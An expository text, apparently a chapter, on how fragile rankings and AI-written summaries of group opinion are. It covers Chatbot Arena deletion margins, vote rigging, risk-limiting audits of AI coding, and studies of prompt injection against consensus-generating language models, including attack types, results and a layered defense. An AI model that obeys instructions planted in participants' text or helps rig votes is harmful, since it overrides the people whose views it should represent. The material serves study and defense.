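With more than two options, the gap in points between the top two gives a range for the margin of victory. Dey and Narahari (2018) proved in *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* that under any scoring rule, a gap of *g* points puts the margin between g/(2α) and g/α + 1, where first place earns α points and last place earns none. In a Borda count with three options, first place earns two points, so with a 40-point lead, between 10 and 21 ballots would have to change for another option to win.

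If there are too many inputs to read, a random sample can give an estimate of the margin. Dey and Narahari show that the sample size depends on the precision required and not on the total number of inputs. It grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error requires a sample about four times as large. A modest sample can show that the margin is a large share of the inputs, but it can't distinguish a margin of 1 from a margin of 50 among a million.

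### Finding the votes that decide a leaderboard

A leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena has no single tally that shows the margin. Under its Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two chatbots' scores determines the chance that the higher-scoring one beats the other. That chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% with a gap of 1, and 95% with a gap of 3. The site picks the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. At those scores, each chatbot's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, counting a tie as half a win.

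Because of this balance, the most influential losses tend to be upsets. Suppose a chatbot loses to an opponent that it had a 95% chance of beating. Deleting that vote removes 0.95 of a predicted win and no actual win, so the chatbot's score has to rise to restore the balance. Deleting a loss to an equal opponent removes only half a predicted win, so it tends to raise the score less.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, used this kind of reasoning to look for small deletion margins. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they search as follows:

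1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. To test first place, pair the leader with each of the other chatbots. To test the top five, pair each chatbot inside the five with each one outside. Start with the pair whose scores are closest.
3. Estimate how much deleting each vote would narrow the gap between the two. This uses a first-order approximation, which avoids refitting the scores for every vote.
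4. Delete the votes with the largest estimated effects, up to a chosen share of the data.
5. Refit the scores exactly and check whether the pair has changed places. If not, try the next pair.

On a dataset of about 50,000 votes, testing both first place and the top five took under three minutes on a personal computer. Huang and colleagues ran the search on leaderboards judged by people, leaderboards judged by a language model, and, for comparison, two sets of sports results.

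| Dataset | Judge | Deletions that changed first place | Total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | People | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
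| Search Arena (answers using web search) | People | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

Lower places in a ranking can be even less secure. In the human-judged Chatbot Arena data, deleting three votes changed which chatbots were in the top five, and deleting a single pivotal vote changed which were in the top ten.

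Every count in the table is an upper limit on the deletion margin. The exact refit proves that those deletions change the leader, but a smaller set might also do so. The search can miss votes that have little effect individually but a large effect together, so a ranking may be fragile even if the search finds nothing.

Deleting the two decisive votes in Chatbot Arena moved one version of GPT-4 above another. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker chatbot. One vote came from a student who had asked for challenging C++ projects for a CV and preferred a list of mostly general AI projects. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the replies, and both times it rated the losing reply as clearly better. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggested in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters may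 have "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention".

Surprising votes may also be sincere. An operator who deletes them will delete some real minority opinions, which is a serious problem when the purpose is to learn what people value. It is better to use the search to identify votes worth inspecting and to decide whether to announce a single leader.

### Why confidence intervals miss this problem

Leaderboards often publish confidence intervals, which estimate how much the scores would vary from one random sample of votes to another, but these don't measure the deletion margin. Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of each dataset 100 times, and in eight of the nine datasets the leader never changed. In the ninth, the human-judged Chatbot Arena data, the leader stayed first in 77 of the 100 trials, each of which deleted about 575 votes, although deleting two well-chosen votes is enough to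 replace it.

Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking in which chatbots with overlapping intervals can share a place, which helps only a little. With human judges, changing the group in first place took 29 deletions, compared with 2 to replace the leader in the ordinary ranking. With a language model as judge, it took 75 compared with 9. In Search Arena, changing the group took fewer deletions than replacing the leader, 25 compared with 61, because the group changes whenever any chatbot joins or leaves it.

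Much of the fragility comes from close scores among the top chatbots. When Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the second-placed chatbot, the number of deletions needed to change the leader rose from 2 to 38. Removing the second- to fifth-placed chatbots raised the number to 63, which is still 0.1% of the original dataset.

MT-bench is the most robust of the chatbot leaderboards, and Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully written questions and expert judges are the reason. Its human judges were mostly graduate students, whereas anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena. But MT-bench compares only six chatbots, and the leader may have been further ahead. The results can't distinguish between these explanations. Replacing human judges with a language model doesn't reliably help, since it raised the count in Chatbot Arena but lowered it in MT-bench.

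### How many added votes raise a chatbot's rank

Deleting votes usually requires access to the data, but anyone can add votes to a public leaderboard. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of adding rigged votes to a copy of the site's records, which contained about 1.7 million votes on 129 chatbots. They warned the site in September 2024 and did not rig the live leaderboard.

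Researchers found that hundreds of added votes could raise a chatbot's rank. With 20,000 added votes, a little over 1% of the total, their best methods raised a chatbot by about ten places on average, compared with about four for simpler methods. When 100,000 honest votes arrived at the same time, the gain shrank by only about one place.

The promoted chatbots started at about 92nd place on average, where neighboring scores are probably close together. The experiment therefore shows that the middle of the ranking is easy to manipulate, but not how hard it would be to reach first place.

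Min and colleagues tested three defenses:

- **Suspending repetitive voters.** The site blocks anyone who gives the same answer many times in a row. Even with a limit of 100 identical votes, this removed 80% of the gain from one simple method, but it does nothing against a rigger who varies the answers.
- **Testing for unusual voters.** A statistical test compares each person's votes with the normal pattern. It caught some methods well. When riggers mixed in ordinary-looking votes, detection fell to about 20%, and they kept most of their gain.
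- **Discarding unlikely votes.** The site ignores a vote if past results gave the losing chatbot a high chance of winning. At the strictest setting tested, a 70% chance, the best methods still gained six or seven places instead of nine or ten.

The third defense also discards honest votes. If one chatbot beats another in 75% of honest comparisons, a 70% cutoff removes the 25% that favor the weaker chatbot. The ranking then drifts toward the order set by past votes, and an underrated chatbot's score becomes harder to correct.

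### Risk-limiting audits

When an AI labels written comments as for or against, its mistakes can distort the margin, or even produce the wrong majority, without any manipulation. If it reports 1,040 for and 960 against but has misread 40 opposing comments as supportive, the true split is even.

Election officials have the same problem with machines that count ballots, and some solve it with a risk-limiting audit. People examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand. *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) reports that fifteen US states authorized or required such audits at the time.

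The *risk limit*, written α, is the largest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome. With a limit of 5%, a wrong outcome leads to a full hand count at least 95% of the time. *Auditing Indian Elections* (Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues, 2019) explains that this holds whether the cause is an accident, a software bug or an attacker who knows how the audit works. The outcome here means who won, so the audit can confirm it even if the exact totals are slightly off.

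There are two main kinds of audit. In a *comparison audit*, people read each sampled item and check it against the machine's record of it. In a *polling audit*, they read and tally the sample without looking at the machine's record of each item.

Comparison audits need far fewer readings in close contests but are often awkward in elections. Some machines shuffle the ballots to protect secrecy, which makes it hard to match a ballot to its record. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, propose ways around this problem. A public consultation rarely has it, since the operator can store each comment and its coding under the same number.

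### Auditing 2,000 comments

The size of a comparison audit depends on the *diluted margin*, μ, which is the lead divided by the total number of items, including unclear ones. It is 80/2,000, or 0.04, for a count of 1,040 to 960, and 0.30 for a count of 1,300 to 700.

A short calculation explains why a comparison audit can be small. If the reported 1,040–960 majority is wrong, the AI must have misread at least 40 opposing comments as supportive, or 2% of the total. The chance of drawing 149 comments at random and missing all such errors is at most 0.98¹⁴⁹, just under 5%. The formula that Mohanty and colleagues use is slightly more cautious. When the readers find no errors, they can stop after

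n = 2γ ln(1/α) / μ

readings, where γ is a constant of at least 1 that determines how the audit handles errors. With α = 0.05 and the commonly recommended γ = 1.03905, this gives 156 readings for the narrow result and 21 for the wide one.

The usual polling method is BRAVO, which Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), in *BRAVO*, introduced. It keeps a running number that starts at 1. If the AI reports that a share *s* of the comments supports the winning side, each sampled comment for that side multiplies the number by 2s, and each comment for the other side multiplies it by 2(1 − s). The audit stops when the number reaches 1/α, which is 20 at a 5% risk limit. For the 1,300–700 result, the multipliers are 1.3 and 0.7. For the 1,040–960 result they are 1.04 and 0.96, so each comment provides little evidence. Rivest (2018), in *DiffSum*, gives this estimate of the number of readings, where *m*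 is the true margin as a share of the votes:

n = 2 ln(1/α) / m²

| Reported split | Diluted margin | Comparison audit, no errors found | Polling audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,040–960 | 0.04 | 156 | 3,745 |
| 1,100–900 | 0.10 | 63 | 600 |
| 1,300–700 | 0.30 | 21 | 67 |

For the narrowest result, the polling estimate exceeds the number of comments. This can happen because the formula assumes that readers return each comment to the pile and may draw it again. A standard correction for setting aside comments already read would reduce the estimate to roughly 1,300, which is still about two-thirds of the pile, so the operator might as well read everything.

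The gap between the methods widens as the contest gets closer, because halving the margin doubles the size of a comparison audit but quadruples the size of a polling audit. Lowering the risk limit from 5% to 1% increases the sample much less, from 156 readings to 240 in the comparison audit of the narrow result. The online calculator *rlacalc* computes sample sizes for both kinds of audit.

These figures also show why checking a fixed percentage is a poor rule. India's Election Commission planned to check the paper records from 5% of polling booths in each district, and Mohanty and colleagues argue that this would not provide strong evidence. Re-reading 5% of 2,000 comments means 100 readings, which is more than either method needs for the 1,300–700 result but too few for the 1,040–960 one.

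### When the readers find mistakes

Codings that match every human reading are unlikely with written comments. The full formula for a comparison audit therefore adjusts the sample size for each kind of error:

n ≥ (2γ/μ) × [ln(1/α) + o₁ ln(1/(1 − 1/(2γ))) + o₂ ln(1/(1 − 1/γ)) − u₁ ln(1 + 1/(2γ)) − u₂ ln(1 + 1/γ)]

Here o₂ is the number of sampled comments that the AI counted for the winning side but that support the losing side. Correcting one of these reduces the lead by two. The o₁ term counts errors that overstate the lead by one, such as coding an unclear comment as supporting the winner. The *u* terms count errors that understate the lead by one or two.

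In the 1,040–960 case, with γ = 1.03905, each o₂ error (a misreading in the winner's favor) adds about 170 readings, so a single one more than doubles the audit, from 156 readings to 327. Each u₂ error removes only 35. In the 1,300–700 case, an o₂ error adds about 23 readings.

If the AI misreads 2% of comments, half in each direction, the errors roughly cancel and the reported winner is right. But by a rough calculation, about four in ten audits of the narrow result would still end in a full re-reading, because o₂ errors add readings faster than the auditors can complete them. With γ set to 2, the audit tolerates more errors. It needs about 300 readings if there are no errors and averages about 420 at this error rate. The operator must choose γ before the audit starts, so a small trial to measure the AI's error rate is worth running first.

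Polling audits have a different weakness. If the AI reports 65% support and the true figure is 55%, it has the right winner, but BRAVO's multipliers are based on 65%. The running number then shrinks by about 1.6% per comment on average, and the audit will probably end in a full re-reading. Stark's ALPHA method avoids this by re-estimating the winner's share from the comments already sampled. It also works for both kinds of audit, lets readers set comments aside after reading them, and covers the Borda count and other scoring rules.

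### Running the audit

Adapted from elections to an AI that codes comments, a comparison audit has these steps:

1. Count the comments received without relying on the AI's own list. Fuller and colleagues note that errors in this count about as large as the margin can invalidate an audit. If the AI silently skipped 100 comments, sampling from its list would never reveal them.
2. Fix the AI's coding of every comment, so that nobody can alter it once the sample is known, and check that the codings add up to the reported totals.
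3. Choose the risk limit and γ, then draw comments at random.
4. Have people code each sampled comment without seeing the AI's answer, and compare the two. If a comment is missing, count it as opposing the reported winner.
5. After each reading, check whether the formula allows the audit to stop. If it never does, read everything and replace the AI's result.

Checking after every reading is valid because the risk limit covers the whole sequence of checks. With an ordinary significance test, repeated checks would increase the chance of a false confirmation.

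The fourth step assumes that people can tell what each comment means. A ballot usually has a clear mark, but careful readers may disagree about a comment such as "fine, if they fix the buses first." The operator needs written rules for such cases before the audit begins. The audit then tests whether a full reading under those rules would produce the same majority. If disagreements between readers are about as common as the errors that would change the outcome, the audit can't determine who won, whatever the sample size.

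The method also needs an explicit rule that turns codings into an outcome. It can check the count behind a statement such as "a majority supported the proposal", but not a consensus statement that a language model writes directly from the comments. To check that kind of statement, the operator has to test how it changes when the input changes.

### What a correct count leaves open

An audit can show that the AI read the inputs correctly, but not that the inputs were sincere or came from real people. Election audits have the same limit because they depend on a complete and untampered set of valid ballots. Officials have to establish that separately, in what Stark calls a compliance audit. Mohanty and colleagues describe a risk-limiting audit of an unreliable paper trail as "security theater".

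Suppose one person used a chatbot to write 100 of the 1,040 supportive comments. The AI correctly codes all 100 as "for", and the human readers agree. After 156 readings without a discrepancy, the audit confirms a majority in favor. If that person had commented once, the count would have been 941 for and 960 against. Re-reading all 2,000 comments would give the same wrong answer, because the comments are coded correctly but 100 of them came from one person.

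## Testing which inputs tip a language model

An operator can find which inputs are pivotal to a language model's statement by changing one contribution, running the model again and comparing the two statements, even though no formula gives the statement's margin. This takes computing time but no further help from the participants, so the operator can do it before publishing anything.

### Changing one contribution at a time

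A language model rarely writes the same sentences twice, so the operator first needs a way to decide when two statements count as different outcomes. The simplest way is to label each statement as for the proposal, against it or ambiguous. People can do the labeling, or a classifier can if people have checked its labels. If it matters whether the group supports a change outright or only a trial of it, those positions need separate labels.

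Suppose the five residents have each written a paragraph about lowering the voting age. Amina and Ben are for it, Dev and Ewa are against it, and Carla is now undecided. The test has these steps:

1. Run the model on the unchanged paragraphs, say 20 times, and label every statement. The spread of labels is the model's own variation.
2. Put the paragraphs in a different order. A fair summary of five opinions does not depend on who comes first.
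3. Delete each paragraph in turn.
4. Reword each paragraph in turn, keeping its position and reasons. If a longer or more vivid version changes the result, the model is responding to style.
5. Replace each paragraph in turn, once with a sincere paragraph for the other side and once with a text that tries to give the model instructions.
6. Run every altered version as often as the original, and compare the shares of each label.

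Suppose the model produces 18 ambiguous statements and 2 supportive ones from the unchanged paragraphs, and 11 ambiguous and 9 supportive without Ewa's paragraph. Deleting her paragraph raises the chance of a supportive statement from about 10% to about 45%, so it is partly pivotal. Someone who ran each version only once would see a different label 46% of the time, but two runs on the unchanged paragraphs also differ 18% of the time. Without reruns, the tester would attribute some of the model's run-to-run variation to Ewa's paragraph.

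Twenty runs are enough to detect a shift this large, but reliably telling a 10% share from a 20% share takes about 200 runs of each version. Testing more versions also produces more false alarms. Deleting, rewording and reversing each of five paragraphs gives 15 altered versions, which at the usual 5% significance threshold produce an average of nearly one false alarm by chance. The tester should therefore check any striking result with fresh runs.

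Deleting one paragraph at a time can miss contributions that back each other up. If Dev and Ewa make the same argument, the model may write the same statement when only one of their contributions is deleted but a different one when both are. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, accounts for this by averaging the effect of adding a contribution to every possible combination of the others. With eight contributions, there are 256 combinations to run. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) used this measure to check methods that estimate with less computation how much each of eight reviews contributed to a model's summary. The average error was above 150% when every review got equal credit and above 30% when credit was based on relevance, so an operator can't safely guess a contribution's influence from how relevant it looks.

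Testing 2,000 public comments by deleting each one in turn, with 20 runs per deletion, would take 40,000 runs, each over almost the whole collection. Deleting them in 40 blocks of 50 takes 800 runs, after which only the blocks whose removal changes the result need to be split up. This method can miss a block in which two influential comments push the result in opposite directions.

### When order alone changes the answer

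Reordering the inputs is a particularly clean test because it cannot change the right answer. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, tested fifteen language models on a task close to counting comments. They gave each model 2,000 short texts, 1,100 of one kind and 900 of another, and asked which kind was more common, for instance whether more were positive or negative. They then rearranged the same texts in seven ways.

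In every model, accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best order and the worst. The gap was 40 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47 for Grok 4.1 Fast and 70 for GPT-5.4 nano. The models failed at combining the texts, since misreading individual texts can't explain these gaps. Chen and colleagues kept only texts that two of the models had classified correctly one at a time. Even a model that independently misread one text in ten would misidentify the majority in a 55/45 split only about once in a billion attempts.

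The models generally did best when the majority's texts came first, and more than half did worst when those texts were in the middle. The gap between orders tended to widen as the split became more even and the number of texts grew, though it was visible even with 100 texts. Chen and colleagues read 222 records of models' written reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. In 72% of them, the model had mainly worked through texts from the beginning, typically stopping within the first 200. Telling models to process the texts in groups and add up the counts did not consistently help.

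If a consultation feeds comments to a model in order of arrival, an organized group might gain more by submitting early than by submitting often. The operator can remove that advantage by shuffling the comments and comparing the results of several random orders. Even then, the model may base its answer on only a small sample of the comments.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found no meaningful order effect when 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarized up to 300 opinions. It scored summaries on how well they captured each opinion, how informative and neutral they were, and how suitable they seemed for policymaking. The two findings are compatible because a summary can describe both camps well and still name the wrong one as the majority.

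### Overwriting one opinion in a small group

Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, tested what happens when one participant attacks the model. They used opinions that British participants had written for the Habermas Machine in 2023. Their results come in two versions, a paper revised in February 2026 that covers three models and a chapter of Jairo Gudiño-Rosero's October 2026 thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, that covers seven. Both follow the same steps:

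1. Take questions that begin with "Should", each with three to six written opinions. The researchers used 62 questions for testing and 239 for training a defense.
2. Have a classifier label each opinion as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing or ambiguous.
3. Have a language model write a consensus statement, and label that too.
4. Overwrite one opinion with an attack text, then generate and label a new statement. Each set of opinions has up to 80 attacked versions. Some attacks support the proposal and others criticize it. Some tell the model to abandon its task, while others pretend that the task is already finished.
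5. Keep only the cases in which the original statement matched the group's position, and count how often the attack changed the label.

The February paper arranges the groups by net position, the average of opinions scored +1, 0 and −1. The agreement rate, the share of statements that keep their label under attack, dropped sharply near a net position of zero, where opinion was evenly split. Away from zero, critical attacks lowered the rate most for groups that favored the proposal, while supportive attacks lowered it most for groups that opposed it. Labels changed more often for statements on education and the environment than for those on institutions or public spending.

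The thesis compares 35,521 pairs of statements, each with one statement from the original opinions and one from the attacked version.

| Attack | Ambiguous statements that moved the attacker's way | Opposing statements that moved the attacker's way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supports the proposal | 79.2% | 58% |
| Criticizes the proposal | 49.2% | 35.3% |

In all seven models, outputs changed more often for ambiguous statements than for clear ones. Supportive attacks were also more effective than critical ones, possibly because models tend to answer yes. *MillStone* (2025), a test of how arguments sway models on controversial questions, found a general bias toward positive answers.

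The filter in the last step removes a large share of the cases. Before any attack, between 56% and 63% of statements did not match the group's position, both for the Habermas Machine and for the three models in the February paper. Some of these mismatches may not be failures, since a good statement for a group split 3–2 might acknowledge both sides and be labelled "ambiguous". The classifier may also be less reliable on consensus statements, which are more balanced than the participants' opinions on which it was 98% accurate.

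The February version and the thesis report identical mismatch figures, even though they define the group's position differently. The February version counts a group with two people for, one against and two unclear as agreeing, because the net position is above zero. The thesis counts the same group as ambiguous, because neither side has more than half. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution.

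### What an honest count would do

Overwriting one opinion in five can change the result of even an accurate count. Before concluding that models are most vulnerable to manipulation when opinions are evenly split, we need to know how many of the changes would also occur in an accurate count.

Imagine a faithful counter that reads every contribution correctly, treats the attack text as one ordinary opinion and applies the thesis's majority rule. In a group of five, a side wins if at least three people take it, and otherwise the result is ambiguous. With Amina and Ben for the proposal, Dev and Ewa against it and Carla undecided, the split is 2–2–1 and the result is ambiguous. Now a text supporting the proposal overwrites one opinion:

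- If it replaces Dev's or Ewa's, the count becomes three for, one against and one unclear, and the proposal wins.
- If it replaces Carla's, the count becomes 3–2 and the proposal wins.
- If it replaces Amina's or Ben's, nothing changes.

An attack on a randomly chosen opinion would therefore change the faithful counter's result 60% of the time. If the group had split 4–1 against the proposal, the same attack could at most narrow the count to 3–2, so the result would never change.

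*Excess vulnerability* is the share of outcomes that change under attack minus the share that would change under a faithful counter. If a model changed its statement in 80% of attacks on 2–2–1 groups, where a faithful counter would change its outcome in 60%, its excess vulnerability would be 20 points. If it changed its statement in 50% of attacks on 4–1 groups, where a faithful counter would never change its outcome, its excess vulnerability would be 50 points. The tester should also subtract the share of statements that change without an attack, since a faithful counter has no such variation.

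| For–against–unclear | Honest result | Chance that a supportive overwrite changes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–2–1 | Ambiguous | 60% |
| 2–3–0 | Against | 60% |
| 1–4–0 | Against | 0% |
| 0–5–0 | Against | 0% |

The thesis does not break down its main results by exact split, so we can only estimate excess vulnerability by making assumptions. If every group had five members, every ambiguous group was split 2–2–1, and the attacks overwrote opinions at random, the faithful counter would account for 60 of the 79.2 points for supportive attacks on ambiguous groups, leaving an excess of about 19. If half of the opposing groups were split 3–2 and the other half more widely, the faithful counter would account for 30 of their 58 points, leaving an excess of 28. The model's own weakness would then be greater where the majority was clear. With the other assumptions unchanged, this would be true as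 long as fewer than about 65% of the opposing groups were split 3–2.

The calculation also depends on whose opinions the attacks replaced, which the thesis leaves unclear. It describes supportive attacks as targeting contributions that agree with the proposal. If they replaced only those, a faithful count would never change, so any change in the model's output would be excess. Evenly split groups would then really be the most vulnerable. Publishing the split and the replaced opinion for each case would settle the question.

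Excess vulnerability can also be negative. Critical attacks moved 49.2% of ambiguous statements, whereas they would move 60% for a faithful counter, assuming groups split 2–2–1 and overwrites are random. On those assumptions, the models gave the attack text less weight than an ordinary opinion. That would be better than counting it fully, since an instruction to the model deserves no weight as an opinion.

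Attacks probably overturned many clear majorities, whatever the mix of groups. An accurate vote count could move 58% of opposing groups of five to agreement only if nearly all of them were split 3–2. The February paper also shows changes at the extremes of the net-position scale. Reversing one opinion in a group of five moves the net position by 0.4, so if a group starts further than that from zero, any change in the result comes from the model. One dishonest participant can't overturn a 4–1 majority in a vote count, but that majority gives much less protection when a model writes the result.

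### Rhetoric and political direction

In the thesis, attacks that gave the model direct orders or insisted that the group could never agree changed the most statements. Emotional appeals, invented experts and false statistics changed fewer. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that the main weakness is that models confuse participants' text with instructions, and that human-style persuasion matters less.

The experiment only partly supports this, because the categories overlap. Many of the emotional and expert-based texts also tell the model what to write, so the experiment compares blunt instructions with disguised ones. The measure also counts any change of label as a success. An attack claiming that agreement is impossible succeeds if it turns a clear majority into an ambiguous statement, which may be easier than reversing the majority. In the February paper, the differences between types of rhetoric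 had wide margins of error.

To find out who would benefit from successful attacks, the researchers compared each proposal with UK parties' 2024 manifestos. In nearly all the models, attacks changed more statements when they favored the positions of right-wing unionist parties, such as the Conservatives and Reform UK, than when they favored those of left-wing pro-independence parties, such as the Scottish National Party and Plaid Cymru.

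The gap might reflect a political lean in the models, or it might arise because parties take positions on different questions and some of those questions divided their groups more evenly than others. If right-wing parties had clear positions on more of the closely split questions, some of the gap would appear even if the models had no lean. A fairer test would compare attacks in both directions on the same questions with the same splits, using excess vulnerability instead of the raw rate. Any remaining difference would be a serious problem for a public consultation, because equally skilled attackers would have unequal influence depending on their politics.

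### A defense that counts before it writes

The thesis also tests a defense on one of the models, LLaMA 3.1 8B. It has three layers:

1. A separate model, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, reads each contribution on its own and replaces suspected attacks with a note saying that an opinion has been deleted.
2. Other models convert each remaining contribution into a label and a short list of reasons, so that the model writing the statement no longer sees the participant's own words.
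3. Reinforcement learning trains the writing model to list every participant's position, count them, and then write a statement that follows the majority.

| Defense | Outcomes changed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and training to count | 20.2% |

The detector caught 99.3% of the attack texts and flagged none of the genuine opinions, but deleting the flagged texts only reduced the share of changed outcomes from 57.9% to 47.7%. With almost every attack deleted, the model can't have been following the attacks in the cases that still changed. Those changes must have come from losing the overwritten opinion, from the deletion note, or from the model's own inconsistency. Much of the original 57.9% probably had the same causes. The study treats the unattacked statement as a fixed reference that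 matches itself 100% of the time, so it doesn't separate the effect of following the attacks from the model's instability. Replacing one opinion with a harmless text would provide the missing baseline.

Losing an opinion matters most when a group is evenly split. Deleting a random opinion from a 2–2–1 group changes the honest result four times in five, because one side then has two of the four remaining opinions and the other has only one. Deleting any opinion from a 4–1 group never changes it. The thesis allows for this by recalculating the majority without the attacked opinion, but a real operator would still be missing a participant's view. Asking that person to write again is better than continuing without them.

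Training the model to count produced the largest improvement. Giving the model a calculator to tally the opinions, without this training, left 29.6% of outcomes changed. Two methods that train a model to resist injected text, but not to count, left 46–47% of outcomes changed. These results suggest that this model's main problem was combining opinions, and that an operator could avoid the problem by keeping the tally outside the model.

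The defense also changed the label of about 15% of statements when there was no attack. In the February version, this rate was below 20% at most net positions but between 55% and 80% near −0.5. Groups of five can't have a net position of exactly −0.5, so the peak may come from a small number of groups of four or six.

The detector may not perform as well in real use. The researchers tested it on their own attack texts, all human-readable. Attackers who know which detector a consultation uses can keep rewriting their text until it passes, and according to the thesis, no published detector is safe from this. The detector raised no false alarms in these tests, but it might on other questions. Its instructions forbid participants from mentioning AI, which is reasonable in a debate about plastic bags, but in a consultation on how AI systems should behave, the same rule could delete many sincere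 contributions.

### Even splits that turn into verdicts

Even without an attack, the defended model in the February paper reported some evenly divided groups as clearly agreeing or disagreeing. When groups had a clear position, most of the model's remaining errors were ambiguous statements, and it rarely reversed the majority.

The training may be partly responsible. The researchers used only groups with a winner in the reinforcement learning, because including ambiguous cases made the rewards unstable and the results worse. In the thesis, the defended model kept more than 75% of ambiguous statements ambiguous under attack, but when the attack criticized the proposal, 21.1% of them moved to agreement, the opposite of what the attacker wanted. Deletion could produce this pattern. If a critical attack overwrites Dev's opinion and the detector removes it, two people remain for the proposal,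 one against and one undecided, and the majority rule counts that as agreement.

Other experiments suggest that models exaggerate agreement. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) had groups of models stand in for people who had discussed a logic puzzle, with each model starting from a real participant's beliefs. The simulated groups agreed more readily than the human groups, which often ended with some members unconvinced. This evidence is indirect, since models that debate each other may behave differently from one that summarizes a debate.

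Summaries can also lose minority views. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 1,000 Americans gave their views on tariffs and said whether they thought most people disagreed with them. On a scale from 0 to 1, summaries scored up to 0.08 lower for representing the self-described minority than for representing everyone else. The gap was about 0.02 on an open-ended question about how AI was changing their lives. In a comparison that used another method of identifying minority opinions, replacing the real minorities with randomly chosen groups gave a difference of 0.001 to 0.002. The gaps are small but consistent, although the scores come from a trained judging model and match human ratings only moderately.

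An operator can test for this by giving the model opinions from groups known to be evenly split, with no attack, and counting how often it declares a winner. Each question should appear in two forms, such as whether to lower the voting age and whether to keep it at 18, with the opinions unchanged. If the model tends to endorse whatever the question proposes, whoever writes the question has an advantage over the participants. A system meant to abstain on close results must also pass this test, because it cannot abstain on a split it fails to detect.

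### Larger and newer models

The seven models in the thesis were either small enough to run on a single data-center chip or inexpensive commercial versions. They were far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may be better at counting five opinions and ignoring planted instructions. The experiment also tested only the writing step. In the full Habermas Machine, an attacked draft would still have to win both the predicted and the real rankings. In an example that Tessler and colleagues give, it would compete against 31 other drafts.

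When reviewing scientific papers, newer models differ widely in how easily planted instructions sway them. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) planted instructions in papers that models had given low scores. The instructions raised the score in 76% of cases with Gemini-3-Flash, about the same as with the older Gemini-2.5-Flash, but in only 9.5% with GPT-5.4. They lifted 71% of the papers to a score of at least 8 with Gemini-3-Flash and 1.8% with GPT-5.4. The wording of the instruction mattered most, and its position in the paper also made a clear difference.

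These figures cannot replace a test of consensus writing. A reviewer model judges one author's paper, with no other contributors whose opinions could be overridden, so the experiment can't show whether an attack is easier when opinions are evenly split. A low attack success rate with a fixed set of instructions also doesn't show how well the model would resist someone who keeps rewording them.

Resisting prompt injection and counting preferences fairly are separate abilities. In the order experiment, which contained no attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy still varied by 40 points depending on where the majority's texts appeared. An operator who switches to a model that better resists prompt injection should therefore also repeat the reordering and deletion tests, using groups of the same size and split as the real ones.

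## Checking whether labelers gain by misreporting

When an input is pivotal, changing it can change the result, but the person who gave it may still have nothing to gain by lying. This matters in reward learning because the contributors are real people who were invited to take part and have views about how a chatbot should behave. Whether they have a reason to misreport depends on how training uses their comparisons to pick a winner.

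### How RLHF ranks responses

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that standard reward learning ranks responses by Borda count. They define a response's Borda score as the average chance that a random labeler prefers it to another response in the pool. This score gives the same ranking as the usual Borda points.

The result follows from the balance that also holds on Bradley–Terry leaderboards, where each competitor's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Let û(a) be the fitted score of response *a*, and let p(a, b) be the share of labelers who prefer *a* to *b*. For every response *a*, adding up over all responses *b*,

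Σ 1/(1 + e^−(û(a) − û(b))) = Σ p(a, b)

The right side is the Borda score multiplied by the number of responses. The left side is the same increasing function of û(a) for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. According to the Stanford chapter, real pipelines can depart from the Borda order if they oversample long or controversial responses or send different pairs to different groups of labelers.

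### Lying about a response that cannot win

Suppose 51 of 100 labelers rank three responses A, B, C and the other 49 rank them B, A, C. Three of the 49 then falsely rank A last.

| Response | Points if everyone is honest | Points after three lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 151 | 148 |
| B | 149 | 149 |
| C | 0 | 3 |

The three lies make B the winner. In pairwise comparisons, the liars truthfully report that they prefer B to A, and misreport only when they compare A with C. A still beats B by 51 to 49 and C by 97 to 3, but the reward model gives B the highest score. Borda can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from it.

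If the engineers had compared only A and B, no labeler could have gained by lying, as in any two-option majority vote. Including C, a response that nobody wants, makes it possible to gain by lying.

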